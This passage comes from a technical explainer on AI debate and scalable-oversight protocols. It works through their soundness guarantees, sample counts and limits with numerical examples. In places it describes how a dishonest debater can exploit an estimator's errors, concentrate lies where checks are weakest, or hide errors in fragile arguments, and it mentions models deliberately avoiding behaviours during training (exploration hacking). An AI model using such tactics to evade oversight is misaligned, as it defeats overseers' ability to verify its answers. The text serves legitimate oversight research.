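
Honest Alice can play the same way against every Bob, so she can safely commit first. But the soundness proof builds a good Bob for one particular Alice, so he has to commit second. If he committed first, the theorem wouldn't limit what she gained from claims that he estimates badly.

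The same problem can arise in training. Suppose Alice has been arguing from clinical trials and starts to use animal studies. Bob gives each animal study a 0.9 probability of holding up, but only 60% do. Alice can steer debates to animal studies and say "too high", which gains her an average of 0.3 on the judge's ruling. This is about 19 times what a correct answer earns her in the example above. If she trains on these debates before Bob does, she learns to use animal studies whether or not her answers are right. If Bob trains on them first, he lowers his estimates to 0.6 and the gain disappears.

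Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating Bob several times for each update of Alice. Research on leader-follower games supports this. *Uncoupled Learning of Differential Stackelberg Equilibria with Commitments* (2023) describes two methods. In the first, the follower trains until it stops improving before each step of the leader. In the second, which takes less computation, both learn at once but the follower learns faster. *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (2019) explains that the leader then looks almost stationary to the follower, and the follower appears to the leader to have already settled on its best reply.

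In general, the leader's update also has to account for how the follower's reply will shift. In a zero-sum game, this correction vanishes once Bob, the follower, is playing his best reply, because small changes in his strategy then have no first-order effect on his payoff or on Alice's. Alice, the leader, can then use ordinary updates.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also recommend giving the two debaters different jobs, whereas most experiments on debate have used symmetric debaters who differ only in who speaks first. Alice would propose a solution and supply evidence, and Bob would look for flaws and judge how plausible the evidence is. The researchers also recommend using explicit probabilities, which a developer could get by sampling a model's answer several times or by reading off the probabilities it assigns to the words "true" and "false". For example, both debaters could say whether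 each step of Alice's argument seems true, and the developer could compare their probabilities.

### Reading success from the payoff

According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a developer can tell whether training has succeeded by looking at Alice's average payoff. Rearranging the second line of the proof gives

$$\gamma \le 1 - \frac{V(A,B) - \varepsilon R - \alpha}{R}.$$

In the example, an average payoff of 0.0150 would mean that at most 8% of her answers were wrong.

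This works only if Bob is close to his best reply. Suppose Alice is right on half of the questions, which earns her 0.0078 against an accurate Bob. If she also gains an average of 0.0078 from errors in his last estimates, her total is 0.0156, the same as if she were always right and Bob were accurate. A payoff well above 0.0156 would show that Bob is weak, because Alice couldn't exceed that level if his estimates were accurate. Below it, a developer can't tell from the payoff alone how much comes from correct answers. The developer could freeze Alice, continue training Bob and check whether her payoff falls. But it could also stay the same because Bob stopped improving before he reached his best reply.

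A low payoff clearly indicates a problem but doesn't identify its cause. Alice may be giving wrong answers, or she may be giving correct ones but defending them with arguments so fragile that Bob can deny them with little penalty.

### How many debates it takes to see the difference

In the same example, being wrong on a tenth of the questions lowers Alice's payoff from 0.0156 to at most about 0.0141, ignoring the small error terms. This difference is hard to detect if, for example, the payoff of a single debate has a standard deviation of 0.1. The judge's ruling alone would contribute about that much if Bob gave every final claim a probability of 99% and 99% of them were true.

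The average over $n$ debates then has a standard error of $0.1/\sqrt n$. For the difference of 0.00156 to equal two standard errors, we need

$$n = \left(\frac{2 \times 0.1}{0.00156}\right)^2 \approx 16{,}000.$$

This compares one measured average with a known value. Comparing two measured averages would take about 33,000 debates for each.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a much more encouraging figure, stating that $O(\rho^d)$ debates are enough for a useful training signal, whereas a Bob who picks subclaims at random needs about $q^d$. In this example, $\rho^d$ is 16, which the table compares with the number needed under the assumed standard deviation.

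| Levels | Payoff if always right | $\rho^d$ | Debates to distinguish always right from always wrong | Debates to distinguish always right from wrong on a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0625 | 4 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 0.0156 | 16 | 160 | 16,000 |
| 3 | 0.0039 | 64 | 2,600 | 260,000 |
| 4 | 0.0010 | 256 | 42,000 | 4.2 million |

Part of the discrepancy arises because their figure is for an Alice who lies often. Detecting errors on a tenth of the questions takes 100 times as many debates as detecting errors on all of them, because the difference is a tenth as large and the number of debates grows with the inverse square of the difference. The rest of the discrepancy depends on the noise. If most debates end near zero and a few produce a large gain or loss, the noise shrinks as levels are added, and the number of debates grows in proportion to $\rho^d$. If the standard deviation stays at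 0.1, each extra level multiplies the number of debates by $\rho^2$, or 16.

A developer can remove some of the noise by computing Alice's expected consistency reward exactly instead of sampling one combination of answers. This is possible because Bob states his whole distribution. Training can also compare several debates about the same question. Neither change increases the average difference in payoff.

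### Three claims about equilibrium

One could mean three different things by saying that debate leads to correct answers.

The weakest claim is that correct answers are an equilibrium, which leaves open whether there are others. Everyone driving on the left is an equilibrium because nobody gains by switching sides alone, but so is everyone driving on the right. Even if an honest equilibrium is proven to exist, training could still settle on a dishonest one.

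Brown-Cohen and colleagues define a successful protocol by a stronger condition, that every equilibrium gives correct answers. Under the assumptions above, they prove this for approximate equilibria led by Alice, up to the error of $5\varepsilon$. At least one such equilibrium exists because each player in their model has a finite set of strategies.

The third claim is that training reaches an equilibrium, and nobody has proved this for prover-estimator debate. Brown-Cohen and Irving call designing a working training setup the biggest empirical question, and they suspect that the protocol as written may be too restrictive for such a setup.

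Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) divide this gap into parts in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which outlines the argument a developer would need to make before relying on a system trained this way. The developer would have to show that an equilibrium with efficient debaters exists, and that training has reached a local equilibrium, where neither debater can improve through small changes. They would also have to show that this local equilibrium is close to a global one, where no change of any size would help either debater much. Diminishing returns from further training are evidence only that training has reached a local equilibrium.

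For the last step, Buhl and colleagues offer what they call weak evidence: algorithms can quickly solve Stackelberg games small enough to write out as a table, though debate is too large for that. They also worry about exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids trying certain behaviour so that training never rewards it. Ruling this out would require evidence that the model has tried the promising alternatives, and they don't know how to get that evidence reliably.

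Results on leader-follower training leave the same gap. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a fast follower and a slow leader, and guarantees that they converge to a first-order stationary point. There, the slope of each player's objective is zero, but a very different strategy might still do much better. The $5\varepsilon$ theorem compares Alice's current strategy with every other strategy available to her, including the honest one, however different.

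### Learning when there are too many strategies to list

*Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows how to reach global equilibria, but it assumes access to a powerful oracle. It studies two players who repeatedly play a game in which each has $N$ possible actions. If an action is a message of 1,000 bits, $N$ is $2^{1000}$, so an algorithm that checks every action could not finish in practice.

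The measure of learning here is regret, which is how much more a player would have earned over $T$ rounds by always playing the single best action in hindsight. In a zero-sum game, if both players' regret grows more slowly than $T$, their average play approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which neither can gain by changing strategy alone. When both players can randomise freely, committing to a strategy first is no disadvantage in such a game, so Alice's equilibrium strategy would also be optimal for her as leader.

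The helper is an oracle that instantly returns the best action against everything the opponent has done so far. This alone is not enough. An earlier result that Chen and colleagues cite shows that efficient algorithms with such an oracle can still have regret of order $\sqrt N$, which is $2^{500}$ in the example. If the oracle instead finds the best action after adding random noise to the rewards, an algorithm known as Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader achieves expected regret of

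$$O\big(\sqrt{T \ln N}\big).$$

The noise keeps the player from becoming predictable. Chen and colleagues' own algorithm achieves the same bound and also limits internal regret, which is how much the player could have gained by replacing one action with another every time it used the first. Limiting internal regret matters mainly in games that are not zero-sum. Chen and colleagues note that the simpler guarantee is enough for debate.

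The logarithm makes $2^{1000}$ actions manageable, since $\ln N$ is only 693. Ignoring constant factors, average regret falls to 0.01 after about 7 million rounds, and to the 0.0003 that the $5\varepsilon$ theorem required in the example after about 7 billion. A strategy for a whole debate must specify a reply to everything the opponent might say, so $N$ would be far larger still.

The result also concerns the average of all the strategies the players used along the way, so the last version of Alice may not be in equilibrium. The theorem on prover-estimator debate covers single strategies of limited size, so the two results don't combine directly. In practice, the oracle would have to be a training run that reliably finds the best reply, and much of what remains unproved is that training can do this.

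Chen and colleagues tested adding noise with GPT-3.5 as both debaters and the judge, on 100 of the easier questions from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset. Only the debaters could see the passage. In one variant, the researchers added noise to the judge's probabilities before showing them to the debaters. In another, the debaters sampled their replies instead of always choosing the most likely words. Combining the two raised the share of correct verdicts over debates without noise, with a one-tailed p-value of 0.045. This is weak evidence, and it comes from the best of three variants. The researchers also changed only how existing models generated and scored arguments, so the experiment doesn't show whether debaters would reach an equilibrium through training.

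## A later protocol that samples the subclaims that matter most

In prover-estimator debate, Bob needs good probabilities, and the proof that he can have them constructs them for one particular Alice. In 2026, Li and colleagues published a protocol called FBS debate, after fractional block sensitivity, that doesn't use these probabilities. As in the 2018 game, Bob challenges Alice by choosing which subclaim to examine next, but he doesn't have to know which one is false. He works out how much Alice's conclusion depends on each subclaim and draws one at random, favouring those it depends on most.

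### The rules

The question again has a yes-or-no answer. Both debaters know the number of levels $d$, the rule that turns the answers to $q$ subclaims into an answer to the claim, and a limit $\rho$ on how sensitive an argument may be. Alice states her answer, and then each level has three steps:

1. Alice splits the current claim into $q$ subclaims and says whether each one is true. If the agreed rule doesn't turn these answers into the answer she is defending, she loses at once.
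2. Bob computes the fractional block sensitivity of the rule at her answers. If it exceeds $\rho$, she also loses at once.
3. Otherwise Bob draws one subclaim, with probabilities that come out of the same computation. At the next level, Alice has to defend her answer to it.

After $d$ levels, the judge rules on the one claim that remains, and Alice wins if her answer matches the ruling.

In the second step, Bob uses Alice's stated answers, whereas stability in prover-estimator debate is defined by the right answers, which he can't see. If Alice is honest, her answers are the right ones, but a dishonest Alice now has to tell many lies at once. Suppose a claim holds if a majority of 99 papers support it, and $\rho$ is 4. If Alice says that 50 papers support it, the sensitivity is 50 and she loses. If she says 65, the sensitivity is 65/16, or about 4.06, which is still too high, so she has to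 say at least 66. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so she is lying about at least 17 of the 66.

The RSA-2048 argument fails the second step in the first round. Alice says that none of the ten ranges contains a factor, and one wrong answer would overturn her conclusion, so the sensitivity is 10. An honest Alice with a proof of 99 necessary steps fails the same way. The protocol therefore accepts the same class of arguments as prover-estimator debate, and Barnes's objection about honest but fragile arguments also applies to it.

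### How the challenger gets his probabilities

Bob gives each subclaim $i$ a weight $t_i$ and solves the dual of the linear program that defines fractional block sensitivity:

$$\min \sum_{i=1}^{q} t_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad t_i \ge 0 \ \text{ and } \sum_{i\in B} t_i \ge 1 \ \text{ for every sensitive block } B.$$

*Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes this as a fractional hitting problem, in which every sensitive block (every set of errors that would overturn the conclusion) has to receive enough weight. The smallest total is the sensitivity that Bob needs for the second step. Dividing by it gives the probabilities for the third:

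$$p_i = \frac{t_i}{\sum_j t_j}.$$

For the 99 papers, of which Alice says 66 support her claim, the best weights are 1/17 for each of the 66 and zero for the rest, as before. Each of the 66 therefore has a probability of

$$\frac{1/17}{66/17} = \frac{1}{66}.$$

If the claim is false, at least 17 of the 66 answers are wrong, so Bob has at least a 17/66 chance (about 26%) of drawing a wrong one.

The weights aren't always equal. Suppose a claim holds if a dataset is genuine and at least two of three analyses of it are sound, and Alice says that all four statements are true. A forged dataset or any two unsound analyses would overturn the claim. The valid weights with the smallest total, 2.5, are 1 for the dataset and 1/2 for each analysis. Bob therefore picks the dataset with probability 0.4 and each analysis with probability 0.2, which gives him at least a 40% chance of finding an error whichever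 way the claim fails. If he chose evenly among the four, he would find a forged dataset only 25% of the time.

Sampling subclaims uniformly works much worse when Alice pads her argument with irrelevant ones. If the verdict is the majority of three subclaims and doesn't depend on 96 others, a false verdict may rest on only two wrong answers, and a uniform draw has a 2/99 chance of picking one of them. The linear program gives the irrelevant subclaims no weight, which raises the chance to 2/3.

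Query complexity researchers already knew of this kind of checker. Kulkarni and Tal (2013), in *On Fractional Block Sensitivity*, discuss a randomised verifier that has a claimed string of bits and can look up individual bits of the real string. It must accept if the strings are identical, and reject at least half the time if they lead to different results. The expected number of look-ups it needs equals the fractional block sensitivity, up to a constant factor. In the debate, Alice's answers are the claimed string and the right answers are the real string. Bob can't look up the right answers directly, so each look-up becomes another round of debate.

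### Why one wrong answer leads to another

Suppose Alice is defending a wrong answer and has passed both checks. Let $B$ be the set of subclaims that she has answered wrongly.

$B$ can't be empty. If all her answers were right, the agreed rule would turn them into the right answer to the claim, but the first check has confirmed that they lead to the wrong one. $B$ is also a sensitive block, because reversing exactly these answers makes them all right and so changes the verdict. By the conditions of the linear program, $B$ has a total weight of at least 1. By the second check, all the subclaims together weigh at most $\rho$. Therefore

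$$\mathbb{P}[\text{Bob draws a subclaim in } B] = \frac{\sum_{i\in B} t_i}{\sum_j t_j} \ge \frac{1}{\rho}.$$

When this happens, Alice has to defend another wrong answer one level down. The chance of catching her in each round is therefore at least $1/\rho$, whereas a uniformly random choice in the old game could guarantee only $1/q$.

The argument uses nothing about earlier rounds, so the bound holds even if Alice has adapted to everything Bob has drawn so far. The bounds for the separate levels can therefore be multiplied:

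$$\mathbb{P}[\text{Alice loses}] \ge \underbrace{\frac1\rho \times \cdots \times \frac1\rho}_{d \text{ levels}} = \rho^{-d}.$$

If she fails one of the checks along the way, she just loses sooner.

The proof that $B$ isn't empty depends on the agreed rule. If most published papers support a false claim, Alice can answer every subclaim correctly, and Bob has no wrong answer to find. Li and colleagues therefore require that people can easily verify that correct answers to the subclaims settle the claim. The rule may reject any split for which this is hard to verify, and a debater who proposes such a split loses.

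### Repeating the debate

With $\rho = 4$ and three levels ($d = 3$), Alice loses each run with probability at least 1/64 if her answer is wrong. An honest Alice with a suitable argument wins every run, so a single loss is enough to reject an answer. A wrong answer therefore survives $m$ runs with probability at most $(63/64)^m$, which falls below 5% at $m = 191$. This bound holds even if Alice argues differently in each run. In general, $O(\rho^d \log n)$ runs reduce the probability of accepting a wrong answer to below $1/\mathrm{poly}(n)$, where $n$ is the length of the question.

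Li and colleagues describe the choice of $\rho$ as a trade-off between allowing sensitive arguments and the computation needed to verify them. The table shows this trade-off for three-level debates in which every split is a majority vote of the kind listed. The figures follow from their theorem but don't appear in their paper.

| Subclaims that Alice says are true | $\rho$ | Guaranteed chance of a catch per run | Runs for a 95% chance of a catch | Claims at the lowest level |
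|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 | 3.9 | 1 in 59 | 174 | 970,299 |
| 9 of 15 | 4.5 | 1 in 91 | 272 | 3,375 |
| 50 of 99 | 50 | 1 in 125,000 | 374,000 | 970,299 |

In prover-estimator debate, the case with nine of 15 offered no advantage over a complete check at any depth, because each level multiplied the bound on Bob's size by $\rho^2$ and the number of lowest-level claims by only $q$. In the later protocol, each level multiplies the number of runs by $\rho$, so with enough levels, sampling takes less work than a complete check whenever $\rho < q$.

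This saves more work for the judge than for Alice. The judge makes one ruling per run, but Alice must answer $q$ subclaims at every level. In the first row, she gives about 52,000 answers over 174 runs, compared with 980,000 subclaims in the complete argument. In the second row, she gives 12,240 answers, but the complete argument has only 3,615 subclaims, so she would do less work by answering each one once and reusing the answers.

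### What the linear program costs

Li and colleagues call Bob's strategy efficiently computable but state a running time only for Alice. Bob's linear program has only $q$ weights, but it has a condition for every sensitive block, and there can be up to $2^q - 1$ blocks. That is at most 7 for three subclaims, 32,767 for 15 and about $6 \times 10^{29}$ for 99. Bob can ignore any block that contains a smaller one, but the majority with 66 of 99 still leaves about $2.5 \times 10^{15}$ conditions, one for each group of 17 papers.

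He doesn't have to list them in that case, because the 66 papers are interchangeable and the weight of 1/17 follows from a short formula. The same is true of any rule that only counts how many subclaims hold. Rules without such symmetry are harder. Aaronson's *Algorithms for Boolean Function Query Properties* gives an algorithm for block sensitivity, the version of the measure that allows only whole-number weights on blocks. It takes about $N^{2.322}$ steps, where $N = 2^q$ is the number of combinations of answers. Aaronson also notes that certificate complexity, the whole-number version of Bob's program, is NP-complete to compute unless the input is a complete table of the rule's verdicts.

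Fractional weights don't remove the difficulty. If the agreed rule can be any small circuit, Bob must first find out whether any combination of answers gives a different verdict. This is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete, so he can be fast only when $q$ is small or the rule has a convenient form. Li and colleagues assume a "rather simple" rule that everyone agrees on in advance.

For small $q$, he still needs far less computation than the estimator. With 15 subclaims, he solves a program with at most 32,767 conditions, whereas the bound on the estimator's size included a factor of $2^{45}$, or about $3.5 \times 10^{13}$, before accounting for depth or accuracy.

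### The two guarantees compared

Prover-estimator debate limits a dishonest Alice's expected payoff, which is close to zero against a good Bob if she is always wrong. In FBS debate with $\rho = 4$ and three levels, an Alice who is always wrong may still win 63 runs out of 64, so one victory is almost no evidence that she is right. But an honest Alice never loses, so a loss reveals a wrong answer. If Alice is wrong on a tenth of the questions, she loses at least one run in 640 on average, and about 1,900 debates give a 95% chance of seeing a loss. Detecting the same error rate with three levels of prover-estimator debate took 260,000 debates under the noise assumed in that calculation. The figure of 1,900 requires a judge who hardly ever errs. If 1% of rulings are wrong, an honest Alice loses one run in 100, so a few losses no longer show that Alice is giving wrong answers.

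The new guarantee also covers each question separately. The soundness theorem for prover-estimator debate bounds an average, so the estimator could be certain of the wrong answer to one question in 400 without violating it. In the later protocol, Bob's chance of catching an error by sampling depends only on the argument he is checking. Someone with one important question can run 191 debates on it and limit the risk of accepting a wrong answer to 5%. A right answer can still fail if Alice has no sufficiently robust argument for it.

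In FBS debate, one strategy for Bob works against every Alice, so the result no longer depends on a Stackelberg equilibrium with Alice as leader. Li and colleagues call honest play a dominant strategy for both debaters. This is strictly true for an honest Alice who meets the conditions, since she wins whatever Bob does, but only loosely true for Bob. If he knew that a particular paper was fraudulent, he would do better to pick it than to draw at random. The theorem shows that, after enough runs, his prescribed strategy catches a wrong answer with overwhelming probability against any Alice.

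Li and colleagues claim that dominant strategies make training more stable, but they report no training experiment, so the claim is untested for this protocol. It is plausible because Bob has little to learn. When the agreed rule is explicit, an ordinary program could solve the linear program and make the draw, and Alice would train against an opponent that never changes. When the argument is in ordinary language, Bob would need some skill to see how the conclusion depends on its parts. In both cases Alice's incentive to be honest is weak, since with $\rho = 4$ and three levels she may lose only one run in 64 by arguing well for a lie.

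Bob no longer has to know or estimate whether anything is true, but Alice has to know more, because she must commit to an answer on every subclaim and Bob decides which one she defends. In prover-estimator debate, she could steer towards a subclaim she was sure of. Suppose she is right that most of the 99 papers support a claim, but has made honest mistakes about three of the 66 she counts in its favour. Bob draws one of the three in 4.5% of runs, and she may lose all of those. A skilled liar may lose only 1.6% of runs. The completeness theorem excludes this case by assuming that Alice can answer every subclaim correctly, and the protocol depends heavily on that assumption.

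### A lower limit for any checker

Li and colleagues also prove that no other way of checking the same decomposition can do much better. They combine the judge and an honest Bob into a single checker, who sees the whole tree of subclaims and can talk to Alice without limit. The checker can put $m$ questions to the source of human judgment and can choose each one in light of the earlier answers. Suppose that every split in the tree has a sensitivity of at least $\rho$, and that the checker must reach the right verdict with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ whatever the judgments turn out to be. Then

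$$m \ge (1 - 2\varepsilon)\,\rho^d.$$

For $\rho = 4$, three levels and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the limit is 58 questions. FBS debate uses 191, about three times as many.

The reason is easiest to see with one level and the 99 papers. If a checker examines only two of the 66 supporting papers, then however the checker chooses them, there is some group of 17 that has at most a $2 \times 17/66$, or 52%, chance of including a paper the checker examines. The right verdict if all 66 papers hold up differs from the right verdict if exactly those 17 fail, but Alice argues the same way in both cases. Unless the checker examines one of the 17, the two cases look identical and the checker gives the same verdict in both, which is wrong in one of them. This happens at least 48% of the time.

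More generally, however a checker spreads its attention over the subclaims, some sensitive block receives at most $1/\rho$ of it. So no other way of drawing a subclaim could guarantee Bob a better chance of a catch in a single round. For $d$ levels, the proof starts with such a block at the top, then takes another within each of its subclaims, and so on. The shares multiply, so the resulting set of lowest-level claims receives at most $1/\rho^d$ of the checker's attention. Kulkarni and Tal cite a related result, that the sensitivity of one rule nested in another is at most the product of the two rules' sensitivities.

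### What the limit rests on

The proof assumes that all the questions at the bottom of the tree are different. If 99 subclaims all came down to the same question, one ruling would settle them all. Subclaims in real arguments often share evidence, for example when dozens of papers analyse the same survey, and a checker may then need far fewer than $\rho^d$ questions. The theorem also applies only to a given tree. Li and colleagues say in their abstract that no protocol for this class of problems can outperform theirs with black-box access to human judgments, but someone who found a less sensitive decomposition of the same claim could check that decomposition with fewer questions.

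The other main assumption is that human judgment is a black box, so one ruling doesn't help predict the next. The limit covers Bob's questions to this black box as well as the judge's, so it doesn't contradict the 2018 game, in which the judge rules only once. Bob in that game has unlimited computing power and already knows where the error is. Li and colleagues note that doubly-efficient debate could also reduce the number of questions to one, but the debaters would then need time of order $q^d$.

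Li and colleagues suggest two ways to get past the limit. First, a protocol might exploit what Bob knows or what Alice can't compute. Their Bob chooses at random even if he could solve the same problems as Alice. Second, a protocol could stop treating human judgment as a black box. Classical interactive proofs let a single prover convince a verifier of anything in PSPACE, but they use the code of the computation, and Li and colleagues find it implausible that anyone could read the code of human judgment.

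A weaker assumption about the black box might still help. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) show in *How to Avoid Debate* that a verifier needs only one query if the source of answers is a low-degree polynomial, whose values at different points constrain one another. They have in mind databases such as the web, which a standard construction can convert into such a polynomial. The construction starts from a complete table of answers, which doesn't exist for human judgment.

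## Step-by-step checking and proofs by a single prover

In FBS debate, the judge must answer many questions because Bob doesn't know where Alice's error is. In doubly-efficient debate, Alice has to write out every step of her reasoning, so Bob can redo the work and point to a wrong step, and the judge only has to check that one. Other protocols have no Bob, and a verifier spot-checks the work of a single untrusted prover.

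### Writing out the whole computation

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras treat a task as a computation of $T$ steps, some of which require a person's judgment. Their example is a meta-analysis of whether caffeine helps college students learn. A researcher writes the plan in ordinary language: search the literature, leave out studies with clear methodological flaws, and run the statistics. The second step requires judging whether each study has such a flaw.

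If everyone gave the same answer to every such question, the debate would work like the cross-examination of a circuit, with steps in place of gates, and would need a constant number of human judgments, however long the record is. The name "doubly-efficient" refers to the efficiency of both the debaters and the judge. An honest debater needs time of order $T \log T$, only slightly more than the task itself takes, and the judge needs far less.

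But people disagree, so in the full protocol the answer to a question is a random draw from the answers that different people would give. Each step then works as follows:

1. Alice states the probability that a person would answer yes.
2. Alice and Bob each supply a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two and drop the whole-number part. The result is uniformly random if either of them chose at random, so neither can steer it. The step counts as a yes if the result is no larger than Alice's probability.
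3. Bob may stop the debate. The judge then puts this one question to many people, and Bob wins if the share of yes answers is too far from Alice's probability.

If Bob never stops the debate, the answer drawn at the last step decides the outcome. In the caffeine example, Alice might say that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in some study. If Bob stops her there, human raters look only at that study.

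### Keeping small errors from adding up

Alice could misstate every probability by an amount too small for Bob to object to. Whether this matters depends on the computation. Suppose 1,000 people each answer a yes-or-no question, all of them are certain of their answers, and each probability Alice gives is off by 0.001. If the computation outputs the average, the result changes by at most 0.001. If it outputs whether the number of yeses is odd or even, the result can be wrong 43% of the time.

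The protocol therefore requires the computation to be $K$-Lipschitz. Let $O$ be the source of human answers, $O'$ any altered source, and $M$ the computation. For every question $x$,

$$\Big|\,\mathbb{P}[M^{O}(x)=1]-\mathbb{P}[M^{O'}(x)=1]\Big| \;<\; K\cdot\sup_z\Big|\,\mathbb{P}[O(z)=1]-\mathbb{P}[O'(z)=1]\Big|.$$

The right side contains the largest change in the probability of any single answer. $K$ is about 1 for the average and about 1,000 for odd or even. The condition resembles the stability condition in prover-estimator debate, with $K$ in place of $\rho$. But it covers the whole computation at once and treats the answers as separate draws, whereas $\rho$ also allows for errors that occur together.

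The protocol sets $d = \lceil 150K \rceil$ (here $d$ is a measure of precision and has nothing to do with levels). An honest Bob stops the debate when Alice's probability differs from his own estimate by at least $1/(2d)$. The proof bounds what can go wrong at each step and adds up the results. If Alice's claim is false, her chance of winning is at most

$$\frac13+\frac1{150}+\frac1{25}+\frac1{50}=\frac25.$$

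The first term is the chance that an accurate run of the computation would output yes. The second is the most Alice can gain from small misstatements, however many steps there are. The third covers large misstatements that Bob misses or the judge gets wrong. The last covers Bob stopping by mistake, which has a chance of at most $1/(50T)$ at each of $T$ steps. An honest Alice with a true claim wins at least 3/5 of the time. Because 2/5 and 3/5 are close, one debate is weak evidence, and a majority vote needs about 65 debates to be right 95% of the time.

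### Twenty million judgments

When Bob stops a debate, the judge collects $192\,d^2 \log 100$ human answers to the disputed question. The proof needs these samples to keep the judge's error below 1/50, which fixes the logarithm as the natural one. For $K=1$, the lowest value of practical interest, this comes to

$$192 \times 150^2 \times \ln 100 \approx 19.9 \text{ million}.$$

At ten seconds per answer, that is about 55,000 hours of work on one step of one debate. The number doesn't depend on $T$, so it counts as constant in the theorem, but it grows with $K^2$. The protocol needs fewer judgments than checking everything only when $K$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt T$.

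Part of this comes from a loose bound in the proof. Hoeffding's inequality, a sharper standard bound on sampling error, gives the same guarantee with 3.3 million answers. Most of the rest is needed because the judge has to notice when Alice is off by 1/600. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* also comes with a computer-checked proof, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, written for the proof assistant Lean 4. The two proofs use different constants, and Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras advise readers in doubt to trust the ones in the Lean proof.

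The debaters also have to consult human judgment, which they do by predicting what people would say. For a computation of 1,000 steps with $K=1$, the prescribed strategy draws about 50 million predicted answers at every step. People answer questions only during training. Once the system is in use, the two models still debate, and users trust Alice's output unless Bob objects.

### Why obfuscation fails here

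An obfuscated argument works because a short claim can stand for a search that nobody can carry out. Doubly-efficient debate doesn't allow such claims. Alice could argue by trial division that RSA-2048 is prime, but she would have to write out about $2^{1024}$ divisions. She could write out a primality test instead, but a correct run ends with "composite", and Bob would find any falsified step by running the test himself. One debater must be honest and predict human judgments accurately, but the other gains nothing from having unlimited computing power.

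The method is limited to arguments that someone can write out in full. Alice may propose a solution without saying how she found it, but she must also supply a justification that people could check from start to finish if they had enough time. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras call this a key requirement and limitation of their results. The 2018 game could handle exponentially long arguments, and prover-estimator debate and FBS debate try to regain some of that ability.

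### What a black box does to the classical theorems

All these forms of debate need a second capable model. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen and colleagues object that the two models may differ in ability or may both be untruthful. Classical interactive proofs seem to offer an alternative, since they work for every problem in PSPACE with a single untrusted prover.

But the theorem behind them, IP = PSPACE, fails once the computation can consult a black box such as human judgment, because its proof has to turn the code of the whole computation into polynomials. The 2018 result on debate, by contrast, relativizes, meaning that it stays true whatever black box everyone can consult.

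In the odd-or-even computation, suppose Alice records 1,000 human judgments, changes one of them, and reports the opposite result. The rest of her record is consistent. A verifier who asks people ten of the 1,000 questions has a 1% chance of including the altered one, and can't improve those odds by choosing questions cleverly, because the other 999 answers give no information about it. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no efficient interactive proof can cover every computation of this kind. An honest Bob would point to the altered answer, so the verifier would need to ask people only that one question.

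### Spot checks on robust computations

Chen and colleagues therefore restrict the computations instead of adding a debater. They call a computation $\varepsilon$-robust if changing at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the black box's answers never changes the output. So Alice must falsify more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the answers to defend a wrong output. If she has committed to all her answers in advance, a verifier who checks $t$ of them at random finds no false answer with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^t$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, 29 checks bring this probability below 5%.

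The verifier must also check that Alice asked the right questions and computed the output correctly from her recorded answers. Classical methods apply here because no human judgment is involved. Checking is harder when later questions depend on earlier answers, since one false answer can lead Alice to a different question whose recorded answer is accurate. The definition of robustness therefore counts an answer as false only if it is wrong for the question Alice actually reached.

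One version of the protocol is sound against a prover with unlimited computing power, but the verifier's work still grows with the size of the computation. In a version that requires less work from the verifier, Alice commits to her answers with a cryptographic fingerprint, and the verifier needs only $O(1/\varepsilon)$ human judgments and a constant number of rounds. Its guarantee covers only provers who can't break the cryptography. Both versions rely on choosing checks at random, because Alice could put false answers wherever she knew the verifier wouldn't check. For non-interactive proofs, *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (2026) reports a further limit on deterministic public verification that remains even when the computation is robust.

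### Robustness and fractional block sensitivity

Robustness is a stricter demand than the one FBS debate makes. The linear program from that protocol shows why, although the derivation comes from neither paper. Take a claim with $q$ subclaims, and let $b$ be the smallest number of answers that someone would have to reverse to change the verdict. If the rule is $\varepsilon$-robust at those answers, then $b > \varepsilon q$. Now give every subclaim a weight of $1/b$. Each sensitive block has at least $b$ members, so it receives a total weight of at least 1, as the program requires. The weights sum to $q/b$, and the fractional block sensitivity is the smallest sum that any valid weights can have. Therefore

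$$\rho \;\le\; \frac{q}{b} \;<\; \frac1\varepsilon.$$

So a robust argument always has low sensitivity, but an argument with low sensitivity need not be robust.

| Agreed rule and true subclaims | $\rho$ | $q/b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of 99, of which 66 are true | 3.9 | 5.8 |
| Majority of three, all true, plus 96 irrelevant subclaims | 1.5 | 49.5 |
| Ten necessary steps, each a majority of nine true pieces of evidence | 18 | 18 |
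| All 99 must be true | 99 | 99 |

The gap is largest in the second row, where most of the subclaims are irrelevant.

The third row is also relevant to Chen and colleagues' suggestion that people could make many tasks robust through redundancy, for instance by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This protects against honest mistakes, which occur at random, but a lying prover can concentrate her false answers on a single step. She then has to falsify only five of the 90 answers, or one in 18, instead of one in ten without the extra evidence, so the verifier needs more checks.

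Suppose an argument has three levels of majorities, and 66 of 99 subclaims agree at each split. With a single prover, checking lowest-level claims uniformly at random takes about 590 rulings for a 95% chance of catching an error, compared with 174 in FBS debate. The lower limit of $\rho^d$ for any checker applies to both protocols. The single prover also has to commit to answers for all 970,299 lowest-level claims, whereas Alice gives about 52,000 answers in FBS debate. However, the single-prover protocol doesn't require computing the weights of a linear program.

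### Rewinding the prover

When the prover is an AI model, the verifier can save the model's state and restore it later. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) uses this to bind Alice to her answers without cryptography.

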